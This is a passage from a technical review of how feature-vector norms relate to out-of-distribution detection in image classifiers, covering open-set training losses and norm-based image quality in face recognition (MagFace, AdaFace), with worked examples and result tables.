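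Sun, Guo and Li attributed the high activations to batch normalisation, which subtracts each channel's training mean and divides by its training standard deviation. Suppose these are 2 and 0.5 in some channel. A familiar activation of 2.5 becomes 1. If unfamiliar images average 4 in that channel, their average after normalisation is (4 − 2)/0.5 = 4. Subtracting the unfamiliar images' own average would instead give 0. When Sun, Guo and Li normalised with statistics from the unfamiliar data, the abnormal activations largely disappeared.

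ReAct replaces each feature $h_i$ with $\min(h_i, r)$, where $r$ is a cap chosen from the training activations. Imagine 100 units, all at 0.5 for a familiar image. For an unfamiliar image, 90 are at 0.3 and 10 are at 3. The cap is 1:

| Image | L1 norm | L2 norm | L1 norm after cap | L2 norm after cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50 | 5.0 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Unfamiliar | 57 | 9.9 | 37 | 4.3 |

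The unfamiliar vector is longer at first and shorter afterwards. Most of its units respond weakly, as the low-rank and missing-feature accounts predict, but ten units respond strongly enough to make the vector longer at first.

Later tests of ReAct show that this picture doesn't hold for every network. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, included it as a baseline on a standard ResNet-50, and Müller and Hein used it on their 44 networks with a cap that cuts 1% of the training activations. On NINCO, the FPR95 of the energy score changed as follows:

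| Network | Energy | Energy with ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Peng and colleagues | 49.8% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-50, Müller and Hein | 94.7% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-101, Müller and Hein | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 38.3% | 35.1% |
| ViT-L with augreg, pretrained | 39.0% | 27.3% |
| Average of Müller and Hein's 44 networks | 58.6% | 57.6% |

Müller and Hein's two ResNets use weights from a newer PyTorch training recipe. On their ResNet-50, ReAct, which caps activations, lowered the AUROC of energy from 55.0% to 23.7%, far below chance. The cap must have reduced the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, which would happen if the familiar images relied more on very strong activations. The cap may also have been badly chosen for this network. Either way, the same architecture can have the problem that ReAct solves or the opposite problem, depending on the training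 recipe.

RankFeat (Song, Sebe and Wang, 2022) uses the feature map before the network averages it into a vector. The map can be written as a matrix with one row per channel and one column per image position, and its squared norm is the sum of its squared singular values. Song, Sebe and Wang found that unfamiliar images tend to have a larger leading singular value than familiar ones, meaning that one pattern of channel activations, repeated at varying strength across the image, dominates the map.

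RankFeat subtracts that pattern before computing the score. Suppose a familiar map has singular values 5, 4 and 3, and an unfamiliar one has 9, 2 and 1. Their norms are 7.1 and 9.3, but removing the largest singular value from each reduces them to 5 and 2.2. The effect resembles ReAct's, but RankFeat removes a shared pattern instead of limiting individual units.

If the map contains no negative numbers, the leading pattern has the same sign everywhere, so averaging over positions doesn't cancel it, and it can make the feature vector long too. Yu and colleagues saw unfamiliar images strongly activate the last block of a ResNet-18, which fits this description, though they didn't measure singular values.

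### Noise that resembles a learned feature

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to reversion to the OCS, and the feature norm goes up in both. In one, images of digits altered to fool an MNIST classifier had larger feature norms than the originals at every layer.

The other exception is the network that predicts age from photographs of faces. Its features shrank under blur, but not under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. As the noise increased, a linear classifier could more easily distinguish the photographs from the training images, yet the feature norm in an internal layer grew and the predictions moved further from the OCS.

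The network also predicted higher ages for noisier faces. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, which noise imitates and blur removes. They don't test this, but it is a natural extension of their account of small norms. Features that match what the weights respond to become longer, whether or not the input is familiar. In the earlier rank-one layer, for example, the familiar vector came out with length 13.5, while an unfamiliar vector that started equally long but had a cosine of 0.98 with the strong direction would come out with length 14.7.

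This case makes it hard to predict the norm from the amount of distortion alone. The norm also depends on which features the network uses for its task. For example, an age predictor's features may respond to noise that a digit classifier would filter out.

### Simple images that some detectors miss

Peng and colleagues report a "Simplicity Paradox", in which detectors that pick out subtly different images do badly on obviously different ones with very simple content, such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier of photographs. They attribute this to neural collapse, which squeezes nearly all the variation in the features into the few directions that separate the classes. An unfamiliar image that differs from familiar ones only in the remaining directions would then be close to them by an ordinary distance measure.

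Their own detector, D-KNN, divides each feature vector by its norm and splits the result into a part along the main directions and a part along the rest. It measures the distance to a near neighbour in each part, puts the two distances on a common scale and averages them with weights. These are the FPR95 values for Wide ResNet-28-10 networks:

| Score | CIFAR-10 network, MNIST | CIFAR-10 network, SVHN | CIFAR-100 network, MNIST | CIFAR-100 network, SVHN |
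|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 10.8% | 55.1% | 2.8% | 84.8% |
| Energy | 0.1% | 46.1% | 0.01% | 87.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 26.2% | 16.8% | 100.0% | 44.3% |
| KNN | 24.2% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| D-KNN | 2.1% | 17.2% | 2.3% | 32.0% |

The distance scores miss many digits, and D-KNN largely fixes this. But the paradox isn't general, since the energy score detects nearly every digit on the same networks. Even MSP accepts only 2.8% of the digits on the CIFAR-100 network, although Peng and colleagues warn that networks classify simple images "with high confidence". On house numbers, which are also simple images, the logit scores are the weak ones.

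Neural collapse is a poor explanation for the missed digits. If a digit's features matched those of a familiar photograph in the directions that separate the classes, their logits would match too, and the energy score couldn't distinguish them. Masking by the main directions also can't explain why Mahalanobis distance fails, because that distance amplifies deviations in directions where familiar features hardly vary.

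Short feature vectors would explain both results. They would produce low logits, which energy detects, and would lie near the origin, in the region that the raw Mahalanobis distance accepts. This is a conjecture, which could be tested by measuring the norms of the digits' features. D-KNN discards length, so short vectors can't explain its success, and the digits' features must also differ in direction from those of familiar photographs.

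The theory behind D-KNN assumes much of its conclusion. It supposes that unfamiliar images lie, on average, at least a fixed distance $\Delta$ further from the training data than familiar ones, and that the spread $\sigma$ of the familiar images' distances shrinks towards zero. The share of familiar images wrongly rejected is then at most $4\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, or 4% if $\sigma$ is a tenth of $\Delta$. Neural collapse does not guarantee such a gap for inputs not used in training.

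### Which explanations survive?

The cases contradict different parts of the explanations for small norms:

| Case | Contradicts | Leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO photographs with long vectors | The assumption that features of new classes miss the strong directions of the weights, and the expectation that networks treat new classes like uncertain training images | Filtering of features that do miss those directions |
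| Black and noisy images with short vectors | Nothing in the explanations, only the idea that any detector will notice a short vector | The low-rank and missing-feature accounts |
| Inputs scaled up without limit | Reversion to the OCS as a rule for every very unfamiliar input | The low-rank account for inputs of ordinary size |
| Abnormally high activations (ReAct) | The view that unfamiliar images differ only by lacking familiar features | Missing features in the remaining units |
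| Large leading singular values (RankFeat) | The expectation that the signal of unfamiliar images always fades in late layers | Weak responses outside the leading pattern |
| Noisy faces and altered digits | The rule that more distortion means shorter vectors | The link between norm and alignment with the weights |
| Digits missed by distance scores | Peng and colleagues' explanation through neural collapse, more than any account of small norms | Short vectors as a possible cause |

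The hidden-classifier theorem of Park and colleagues still holds in every case, because it does not rule out large feature norms for unfamiliar inputs. Their further assumption that the hidden confidence and the error bound are both small on such inputs does not hold.

The missing-feature account explains NINCO less easily than it explains a new class that resembles a known one. Sharing most features with a known class could make an unfamiliar vector as long as a familiar one, but for the vector to be longer, the image must activate additional features or activate the same ones more strongly. An ImageNet network has learned features for a thousand classes, so a photograph that combines features of several classes could activate more of them than a typical image of one class. Under this explanation, the long vectors would contain many moderately active units, whereas under ReAct's they would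 contain a few extreme ones. Comparing the L1 and L2 norms of the same NINCO images would help distinguish the two explanations, since a few extreme activations raise the L2 norm proportionally much more than the L1 norm.

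## Can a network be trained to send unknown inputs to the origin?

Ordinary training gives unfamiliar inputs short feature vectors in some networks and long ones in others. Training can also target short vectors directly, using examples of inputs the network should reject. This works well for new images of the same kinds as those examples, but much less reliably for other kinds.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed two losses for this purpose. They had seen that a digit classifier often gives unknown characters shorter feature vectors than digits, and they wanted to increase the difference. They trained on the known classes and on images from other classes, which later papers call "negatives". I will call these images "training unknowns", and classes that appear only at test time "new unknowns".

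### The entropic open-set loss

For an image of a known class, the entropic open-set loss is the usual cross-entropy. For a training unknown, it is the average cross-entropy over all $C$ classes:

$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_c & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } c,\\[4pt] -\dfrac1C\displaystyle\sum_{c=1}^C \log p_c & \text{if } x \text{ is a training unknown.}\end{cases}$$

The second line has its minimum, $\log C$, when every $p_c$ equals $1/C$. The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another, and if they start out equal, the cut raises the average by more than the increase lowers it. The second line equals the KL divergence that GradNorm differentiates, plus the constant $\log C$.

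If the final layer has no biases, all classes get equal probability at the origin, so the loss for a training unknown reaches its minimum there. In the earlier example of three unit-length class weights with cosines of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.2 to the feature vector, this loss is 2.87 at norm 5, 1.19 at norm 1 and 1.10 (the log of 3) at the origin.

If the output layer has biases, the origin may not be a minimum of the loss. For example, if softmax($b$) is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the loss at the origin is 1.42, and the network can lower it by moving the feature vector away from the origin to cancel the biases.

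Even without biases, the origin need not be the only minimum of the entropic loss. Dhamija and colleagues point out that a feature vector at right angles to all the class weights also gives every class the same logit, so the loss on unknowns can be minimized without making their feature vectors short.

### The objectosphere loss

The objectosphere loss adds a penalty on the norm itself:

$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \|h\|,\, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is known,}\\ \|h\|^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a training unknown.}\end{cases}$$

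A known image pays if its norm is below the margin $\xi$, and a training unknown pays for any length at all. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $\xi = 8$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the same three classes give:

| Input | Norm | Entropic part | Norm penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known image of class 1 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 × (8 − 5)² = 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Unknown with the same feature vector | 5 | 2.87 | 0.01 × 5² = 0.25 | 3.12 |
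| Unknown at right angles to all class weights | 5 | 1.10 | 0.01 × 5² = 0.25 | 1.35 |
| Unknown at the origin | 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

The entropic part has the same value for the last two rows, but the norm penalty differs. Without biases, the origin minimises both parts for a training unknown. No other point minimises the norm penalty, so the origin is the only minimum of the sum.

This result applies to one unknown training input whose feature vector can move freely. It doesn't establish where the network will map an image from a class absent from training.

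### The first experiments

Dhamija and colleagues evaluated their networks with a curve they introduced, the open-set classification rate (OSCR). For each threshold on the top probability, it plots two numbers:

- The correct classification rate is the share of known images that get the right label with a probability above the threshold.
- The false positive rate is the share of unknown images that get any label with a probability above the threshold.

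Suppose five known images have top probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and the network mislabels only the third. Four unknown images have top probabilities of 0.97, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. At a threshold of 0.75, the correct classification rate is 3/5, or 60%, and the false positive rate is 1/4, or 25%. AUROC would count the mislabelled image as a success whenever its top probability was higher than an unknown image's.

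Their first network, LeNet++, classifies handwritten digits from a feature vector with only two entries. The training unknowns were handwritten Latin letters. These are the average norms on test images:

| Training | Known | Unknown | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 94.9 | 32.3 | 2.9 |
| Entropic | 50.1 | 1.5 | 33 |
| Objectosphere | 76.8 | 2.2 | 35 |

The entropic and objectosphere losses both send the unknown characters close to the origin, even though the entropic loss does not penalize the norm. This is probably because the feature space has only two dimensions. With ten class weights in a plane, almost no vector except the origin gives ten equal logits, so the norm penalty adds little. Dhamija and colleagues also found that with some random initial weights the entropic loss did as well as the objectosphere loss or better, and they suspect the narrow feature space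 is the reason.

Their second network, a ResNet-18 with 1,024 features trained on CIFAR-10, is a harder test because its feature space has a subspace of at least 1,015 dimensions in which all ten logits are equal. They used half of the broad classes of CIFAR-100 as unknowns in training and the other half as new unknowns in testing. The table shows the correct classification rate when 1% of the unknown images are accepted as known. The "extra class" column is for a network with an additional output for unknowns.

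| Known | New unknowns | Ordinary | Extra class | Entropic | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari letters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Digits | Printed letters (NotMNIST) | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% |

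The gains are large for digits, but the new unknowns closest to the digits are letters, as are the training unknowns. On CIFAR-10, most of the gain on CIFAR-100 images comes from training on unknowns, since the extra class does almost as well as either new loss. On house numbers, the entropic loss does worse than ordinary training.

Multiplying the softmax probability by the feature norm raised the objectosphere network's rate from 36.0% to 43.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 50.7% to 54.5% on house numbers. This is the best evidence in the paper that the norm adds information to the softmax output. The multiplication didn't help in the digit network.

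### Tests on ImageNet

Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, built three test protocols that separate training unknowns from new ones, using the WordNet hierarchy of concepts to control how similar the groups are:

| Protocol | Known classes | Training unknowns | New unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 dog breeds | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animal classes |
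| 2 | 30 hunting dog breeds | 31 other hunting dog breeds | 55 other four-legged animals |
| 3 | 151 mixed classes | 97 mixed classes | 164 mixed classes |

In an earlier paper, researchers trained a ResNet-50 for 120 epochs in three ways, with ordinary cross-entropy, with an extra class and with the entropic loss. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) then combined these three kinds of training with five detection scores. Neither paper tested the objectosphere loss.

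These are the correct classification rates with MSP when 10% of the unknown images get through. The images of the training unknowns are new, and only their classes occurred in training:

| Protocol | Unknowns at test | Ordinary | Extra class | Entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training unknowns | 44.1% | 61.9% | 68.4% |
| 1 | New unknowns | 55.0% | 54.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | Training unknowns | 33.9% | 46.8% | 60.6% |
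| 2 | New unknowns | 44.0% | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| 3 | Training unknowns | 43.3% | 55.8% | 65.6% |
| 3 | New unknowns | 54.0% | 54.9% | 56.8% |

The entropic loss adds 22 to 27 points over ordinary training on unknown classes that appeared in training. On unknown classes absent from training, it adds 12 points in protocol 1, where dogs have to be told apart from things like vehicles and food, and only 3 to 4 points in the other two protocols. Accuracy on the known classes was slightly lower than with ordinary training in protocols 2 and 3 (66.4% against 68.3%, and 76.3% against 77.7%). Bisgin and colleagues attribute this to the loss weighting the training unknowns as heavily as the known images.

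Scoring the ordinary network by MaxLogit instead of MSP takes less computation than entropic training and recovers much of the gain on new unknowns. It gives 65.6%, 50.1% and 51.9% on the three protocols, which is close to the entropic network with MSP on the first, better on the second and worse on the third.

The other change is to stop training early. In protocol 1, Palechor and colleagues found that the ordinary network's rate was 66.4% at epoch 20, against 54.9% at epoch 120, with accuracy only a point lower. They picked the epoch with a validation measure that includes images of the training unknowns, so the network benefited from them indirectly. But in protocol 2, stopping early lowered the rate from 44.3% to 38.4%. Even so, the entropic loss looks less impressive when the ordinary network has a better score or a better stopping point.

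Bisgin and colleagues found that the entropic loss did better than the extra class. They attribute this to short feature vectors, which they believe deep networks naturally produce for unknowns. But they report scores, not feature norms, and the two methods also weight the training unknowns differently, so the difference may have another cause.

### Face recognition

A face recognition system with a watchlist has to identify the few people on the list and ignore everybody else. Vareto, Linghu and colleagues trained a small adapter network for this task on top of pretrained face networks (*Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss*, 2023). They tried both of the earlier losses and their own maximal entropy loss, which treats unknowns as the entropic loss does and subtracts a margin from the correct logit of a known face.

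The table shows the share of listed people whom the system identified when it wrongly matched 1% of the unlisted ones. UCCS contains campus surveillance photographs, and its training unknowns come from the same cameras. IJB-C contains stills and video frames, and its training unknowns come from LFW, a separate collection of mostly clear portraits.

| Test data | Face network | No adapter | Cross-entropy | Entropic | Objectosphere | Maximal entropy |
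|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCCS | VGGFace2 | 44.9% | 54.7% | 57.2% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| UCCS | ArcFace | 70.1% | 66.0% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| IJB-C | VGGFace2 | 32.2% | 32.6% | 37.7% | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| IJB-C | ArcFace | 77.2% | 44.9% | 69.2% | 54.0% | 70.6% |

On UCCS, the three losses that use training unknowns help a little. On IJB-C, adding any adapter to ArcFace makes results worse, and the objectosphere loss does worse than the entropic loss with both face networks. In Vareto and colleagues' plots of the norms, the objectosphere loss reduced the overlap between listed and unlisted people on UCCS, but LFW portraits were not enough to separate the two groups on IJB-C.

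The identification rates don't test the norm directly, because the system compares faces by cosine similarity. Any benefit of the objectosphere loss in the table must therefore come from the directions of the feature vectors. Vareto and colleagues tried scores that use the norm but left them out because of unresolved problems.

### Does the choice of training unknowns decide the result?

The main objection to both losses is that the network learns to reject only the unknowns it was trained on. Dhamija and colleagues found evidence for this in their own digit network. Training with letters as unknowns also protected it against CIFAR photographs, but training with the photographs didn't protect it against letters. A photograph is so unlike a digit that the network can learn to reject it without learning anything about strokes.

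*Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) uses both losses as baselines for a CIFAR-10 classifier and trains with photographs of celebrities' faces as the unknowns. CIFAR-10 has no faces, so this choice may well put the two losses at a disadvantage in the comparison.

Dhamija and colleagues conclude that training unknowns should resemble the known classes. Palechor and colleagues followed that advice in their protocols, but their results show that resemblance isn't enough. In protocol 2, the known classes and the training unknowns are all hunting dogs, so the training unknowns are closer to the known classes than the new unknowns are. Yet the entropic loss gains only 3.6 points on the new unknowns. Perhaps the network learns details that distinguish particular breeds, which don't help with unknowns such as cats.

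Another response is to train on the kinds of unknowns the system will meet. Bisgin and colleagues recommend this where those kinds are predictable, and the results on training unknowns support the recommendation. Vareto and colleagues tested the approach on IJB-C by replacing the LFW portraits with people from IJB-C. The losses then outperformed the pretrained features, and the norms separated better. But those people were also the unlisted people in the test. Vareto and colleagues say real watchlists would hardly ever have such an overlap, and treat the result as an upper reference point.

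### Making unknowns from familiar images

A third reply is to build unknowns from the training images instead of collecting them. Bisgin and colleagues tested PROSER, which mixes the intermediate features of two images from different classes and trains extra outputs to recognise the mixtures. Applied to the ordinary ResNet-50, it slightly raised the correct classification rate on new unknowns in protocol 1 (from 55.0% to 58.5%) and protocol 2 (from 44.0% to 47.4%), but slightly lowered it in protocol 3 (from 54.0% to 51.8%). PROSER did much better in protocol 1 when it started from the entropic network (68.7%).

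Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, also mix features, and they aim explicitly at the norm. Their reasoning starts from neural collapse. If the centred class means have length $m$ and any two of them are at an angle $\theta$, a mixture with shares $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ of two means has length

$$m\sqrt{1 - 2\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-\cos\theta)},$$

which is always less than $m$. With ten classes, an equal mixture has two thirds of the length of a class mean. Wang and colleagues expect near-OOD images to lie between the classes in the same way.

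This length is the distance from the global mean, and a mixture can look less short under other measures. In the earlier example with class means (6, 0, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 6, 0), an equal mixture of the first two is (3, 3, 0, 0). Its distance from the global mean is half that of a class mean, but its L2 norm is 4.2 instead of 6, and its L1 norm is still 6.

BootOOD trains a ResNet-18 until neural collapse sets in and records the centre of the features and their usual distance from it. It then continues training with mixtures as synthetic unknowns. A small extra output called the radius head, together with a squared-error loss, is meant to place the mixtures at one of several shorter distances from the centre. Another loss turns the mixtures away from the class weights, which favours equal logits much as the entropic loss does.

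It is hard to see how these losses, as the paper's algorithm computes them, could shorten feature vectors. The algorithm divides each mixture by its norm before computing the losses, so they depend only on the mixture's direction. It also draws the target distance at random, so the radius head cannot predict it from the features. Removing the radius losses still lowered detection AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 4.2%, more than removing any other part, so they have an effect, but not clearly the intended one.

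At test time, Wang and colleagues discard the radius head and use a standard score. The near-OOD AUROCs show that the norm is rarely the right one:

| Score on the BootOOD network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature norm | 92.4% | 43.1% | 74.8% |
| MSP | 89.2% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| Entropy of the softmax output | 88.3% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Energy | 87.7% | 82.0% | 80.8% |

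On CIFAR-100, unfamiliar images tend to have slightly larger norms than familiar ones. This conflicts with the paper's plot for the same dataset, in which familiar images have larger norms and the two groups barely overlap. Training includes no real images from new classes, so nothing forces them to behave like the mixtures.

The main results use the norm on CIFAR-10, entropy on CIFAR-100 and MSP on ImageNet, in each case the score with the best test result. Wang and colleagues say they chose the score using familiar validation images, but they don't explain how to rank detection scores without unfamiliar images.

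With these choices, BootOOD reached a near-OOD AUROC of 92.4% on CIFAR-10, against 91.5% for NECO and 90.7% for KNN. It reached 83.1% on CIFAR-100, against 81.6% for MaxLogit, and 84.2% on ImageNet, against 82.4% for LogitNorm. These leads are modest, and at least one baseline result is unreliable. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, LogitNorm has an AUROC of 65.6% and an accuracy of 59.6%, but Ding and colleagues measured an AUROC of 92.3% for it with the same architecture and benchmark, which would put it level with BootOOD.

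Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give uniform or unconfident predictions on a separate set of real images, is similar to the entropic loss. On CIFAR-10, it beat BootOOD on near-OOD images, with an AUROC of 94.1% and an FPR95 of 19.7%, against BootOOD's 92.4% and 31.3%. Wang and colleagues report that BootOOD beat it on CIFAR-100. Synthetic unknowns can therefore compete with real ones on near-OOD images, but BootOOD's CIFAR-100 result depends on the softmax output, because the norm fails on that dataset.

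## Why does feature norm track image quality in face recognition?

In face recognition, the feature norm measures how usable a photograph is, regardless of who it shows. A face network is trained to classify photographs of thousands of people, but it is mostly used on people who weren't among them. Engineers therefore discard the class scores after training and keep the feature vector, which this field calls the embedding. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, the system computes the cosine between their embeddings and accepts the match if the cosine exceeds a threshold. The cosine doesn't depend on the norms of the embeddings, so the norm can carry other information.

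### Poor photographs near the origin

Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, ranked 24,502 images of 500 people by the distance of their embeddings from the origin. The 129 images closest to the origin, about half a percent, had extreme views, covered faces, blur or no identifiable face. Images at the 20th, 50th and 90th percentiles of distance looked progressively better, though the researchers judged quality by eye, without a quality score. The work was published in 2017 as *Face and Image Representation in Deep CNN Features*.

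Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017), in *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification*, tested whether feature norm predicts recognition errors. They trained a face network with the ordinary softmax loss and applied it to IJB-A, a difficult test set that groups the images of each person into templates. They sorted the templates into three sets, with norms below 90, between 90 and 150, and above 150. Matching was worst when both templates came from the lowest set and best when both came from the highest, and the differences were large.

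A third early paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reliable Face Recognition* (2020), combines the feature's L2 norm with a predicted uncertainty to reject low-quality face images and images that aren't faces, which reach a recogniser when the face detector makes a mistake. The method needs no labelled examples of such inputs, and the paper reports that it also improves recognition.

### Why a poor photograph gets a short embedding

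Ranjan and colleagues attribute the link between norm and image quality to the softmax loss. Sharp frontal faces are easy to classify and common in the training data, so the network can reduce its total loss by lengthening their embeddings, even if it fits blurred, turned or dark faces poorly. Vaze and colleagues later made nearly the same argument about unknown classes.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears when the loss ignores the norm. ArcFace, a widely used face recognition loss, depends only on the angles between an embedding and the class weight vectors, which serve as class centres. Yet Kim, Jain and Liu (2022) found in *AdaFace* that the norm correlated with image quality about as well in an ArcFace network as in their own.

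The missing-feature account applies to both losses. A blurred or half-hidden face shows fewer of the details that the network uses to tell people apart, so fewer units respond strongly and the embedding is shorter. Some kinds of damage need not shorten an embedding. For example, noise lengthened the features of the age-prediction network that Kang and colleagues trained. In a similar example from the 2020 paper on rejecting inputs, a face network overconfidently matches a richly textured patch to an old man's face.

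### MagFace

In *MagFace*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that existing losses link feature norm to difficulty only loosely. Among 512 training faces in a softmax network, the loss was almost independent of the norm. In an ArcFace network, easy faces had widely varying norms. These results seem to conflict with those of Ranjan and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues, but the measurements differ. Ranjan and colleagues looked at errors on test images, and Kim and colleagues compared the norm with visual quality on a set of images, some of them artificially damaged. A blurred training face can still have a low loss because the network has learned that particular image.

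MagFace makes the link part of the loss. In ArcFace, the logit of each identity is 64 times the cosine between the embedding and the class centre. For the correct identity, ArcFace first adds a fixed margin of 0.5 radians (29 degrees) to the angle, so the face has to lie closer to its class centre than classification alone requires. MagFace lets the margin depend on the norm $a=\|h\|$:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{64\cos(\theta_y+m(a))}}{e^{64\cos(\theta_y+m(a))}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{64\cos\theta_j}} + \lambda\, g(a),$$

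where $\theta_y$ is the angle to the correct class centre and $\theta_j$ the angle to another one. In the settings that did best overall in their comparison, the norm can range from 10 to 110, and

$$m(a) = 0.4 + 0.004\,(a-10), \qquad g(a) = \frac1a + \frac{a}{110^2}, \qquad \lambda = 35.$$

The margin grows with the norm, from 0.4 to 0.8 radians. The second term, $g$, decreases as the norm grows, so it rewards longer embeddings.

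Differentiating with respect to the norm shows how the two parts compete:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 0.256\,P\,\sin(\theta_y+m(a)) - 35\left(\frac{1}{a^2}-\frac{1}{110^2}\right).$$

Here $P$ is the total probability on wrong identities, and 0.256 is 64 times 0.004. The first part pulls the embedding inward, because a longer embedding has a larger margin and is harder to classify. The second part pushes it outward.

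Take three faces with a norm of 35, for which the margin is 0.5. Suppose there are 85,000 other identities, about as many as in the training set, all at 90 degrees to the face. The outward push is 0.026 for each face, but the inward pull depends on the angle to the correct centre:

| Angle to correct centre | Inward pull at norm 35 | Norm at which the forces balance | Margin at that norm |
|---|---|---|---|
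| 30° | Practically 0 | 102 | 44° |
| 45° | 0.0003 | 50 | 32° |
| 60° | 0.256 | 12 | 23° |

The face at 30 degrees is so easy to classify that a larger margin adds almost nothing to the classification loss, so its embedding grows. The larger margin then pulls the embedding's direction closer to the class centre. For the face at 60 degrees, the inward pull is ten times the outward push, so its embedding shrinks. Its margin shrinks too, which reduces the pressure on the network to fit a face that may be unreadable.

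Meng and colleagues prove that the balancing norm is unique and that it rises as the face gets closer to its own centre or further from the other centres. The proof requires $\lambda$ to be large enough, which by their formula means at least 25.8 for the settings above, so 35 is sufficient. They also tried margins from 0.35 to 1.00 and from 0.25 to 1.60, but the proof doesn't cover these variants because they would need a $\lambda$ of about 42 and 87.

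The proof also treats each image's norm as a free variable, but norms in a real network vary much less than in the table. The margins in training ranged only from 0.46 to 0.53 radians, which corresponds to norms of about 25 to 42. The theorem relates the norm to the correct class centre, which a new person doesn't have, so the support for using the norm on new people comes from experiments.

In those experiments, profile faces had norms of around 28 and frontal faces around 35. Images with norms near 15 contained very noisy faces or no face at all. A sharp profile photograph can therefore have a relatively low norm, because the norm reflects how easy the face is to recognise and not just how clear the picture is.

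### AdaFace

Kim and colleagues use the norm to decide how much hard faces should count in training. Some training images are so damaged that nobody could identify the person, and a loss that emphasises hard faces pushes the network to fit these images through clues such as clothing colour or resolution. But hard faces in good photographs are worth learning from, so the loss needs some measure of image quality.

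The AdaFace paper tested feature norm as a proxy for image quality by comparing it with BRISQUE, an automatic score of visual distortion, on 1,534 training images, some of them artificially blurred, cropped or recoloured. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains only about 27% of the variation. Some of the rest may reflect pose and covered faces, which affect recognition but aren't distortions.

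AdaFace first converts the norm to a relative scale. It subtracts the running average, divides by about three standard deviations and cuts the result off at −1 and 1. Call this number $q$. The logit of the correct identity becomes

$$64\,\big(\cos(\theta_y - 0.4\,q) - 0.4\,q - 0.4\big).$$

At $q=-1$, AdaFace's loss is ArcFace with a margin of 0.4. At $q=0$, it is CosFace, which subtracts a constant from the cosine. At $q=1$, the angular margin is negative and the constant is twice its value at $q=0$. Unlike MagFace, AdaFace treats $q$ as fixed when it computes gradients, so the network can't lower the loss by changing the norm.

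The effect appears in the size of the gradient. With the same 85,000 other identities at 90 degrees, the training signal from one face, relative to the maximum under a plain cosine softmax, is:

| Norm | 45° | 60° | 80° | 100° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short ($q=-1$) | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Average ($q=0$) | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Very long ($q=1$) | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

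Among misclassified faces, the signal gets weaker as the face gets harder if the embedding is short, and stronger if it is long. These trends describe the extremes of $q$, and a norm one standard deviation above average gives a $q$ of only 0.33. The effect on unreadable faces is also smaller than these trends suggest, because an embedding with a random direction in 512 dimensions lies at almost 90 degrees to any class centre, where the top and bottom rows are both 0.92.

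On a small network, AdaFace scored 35.4% on a benchmark of surveillance video, against 32.9% for CurricularFace, an earlier loss that adjusts difficulty during training. Replacing the feature norm in AdaFace with BRISQUE gave 34.6%, and replacing it with the probability of the correct identity gave 35.2%. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on using the norm in particular.

AdaFace's advantage seems to depend on damaged training images. In a ResNet-50 trained without artificial damage, AdaFace and CurricularFace scored 40.95% and 41.00% on the same benchmark. When each kind of damage was applied to a fifth of the images, AdaFace rose to 41.8% and CurricularFace fell to 40.8%. This also complicates the comparison with MagFace, which Meng and colleagues trained using mirroring as the only alteration. On IJB-C, a large mixed-quality test set, AdaFace accepted 96.9% of same-person pairs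 and MagFace 96.0%, with each wrongly accepting one in 10,000 different-person pairs.

### How to test a quality score

A quality score is useful if the images it ranks lowest are the ones that cause recognition errors. The standard test therefore discards a growing share of the lowest-scoring images and measures the error rate on the rest. This is usually the false non-match rate, the share of same-person pairs that the system fails to match, at a threshold where it wrongly matches a fixed share of different-person pairs.

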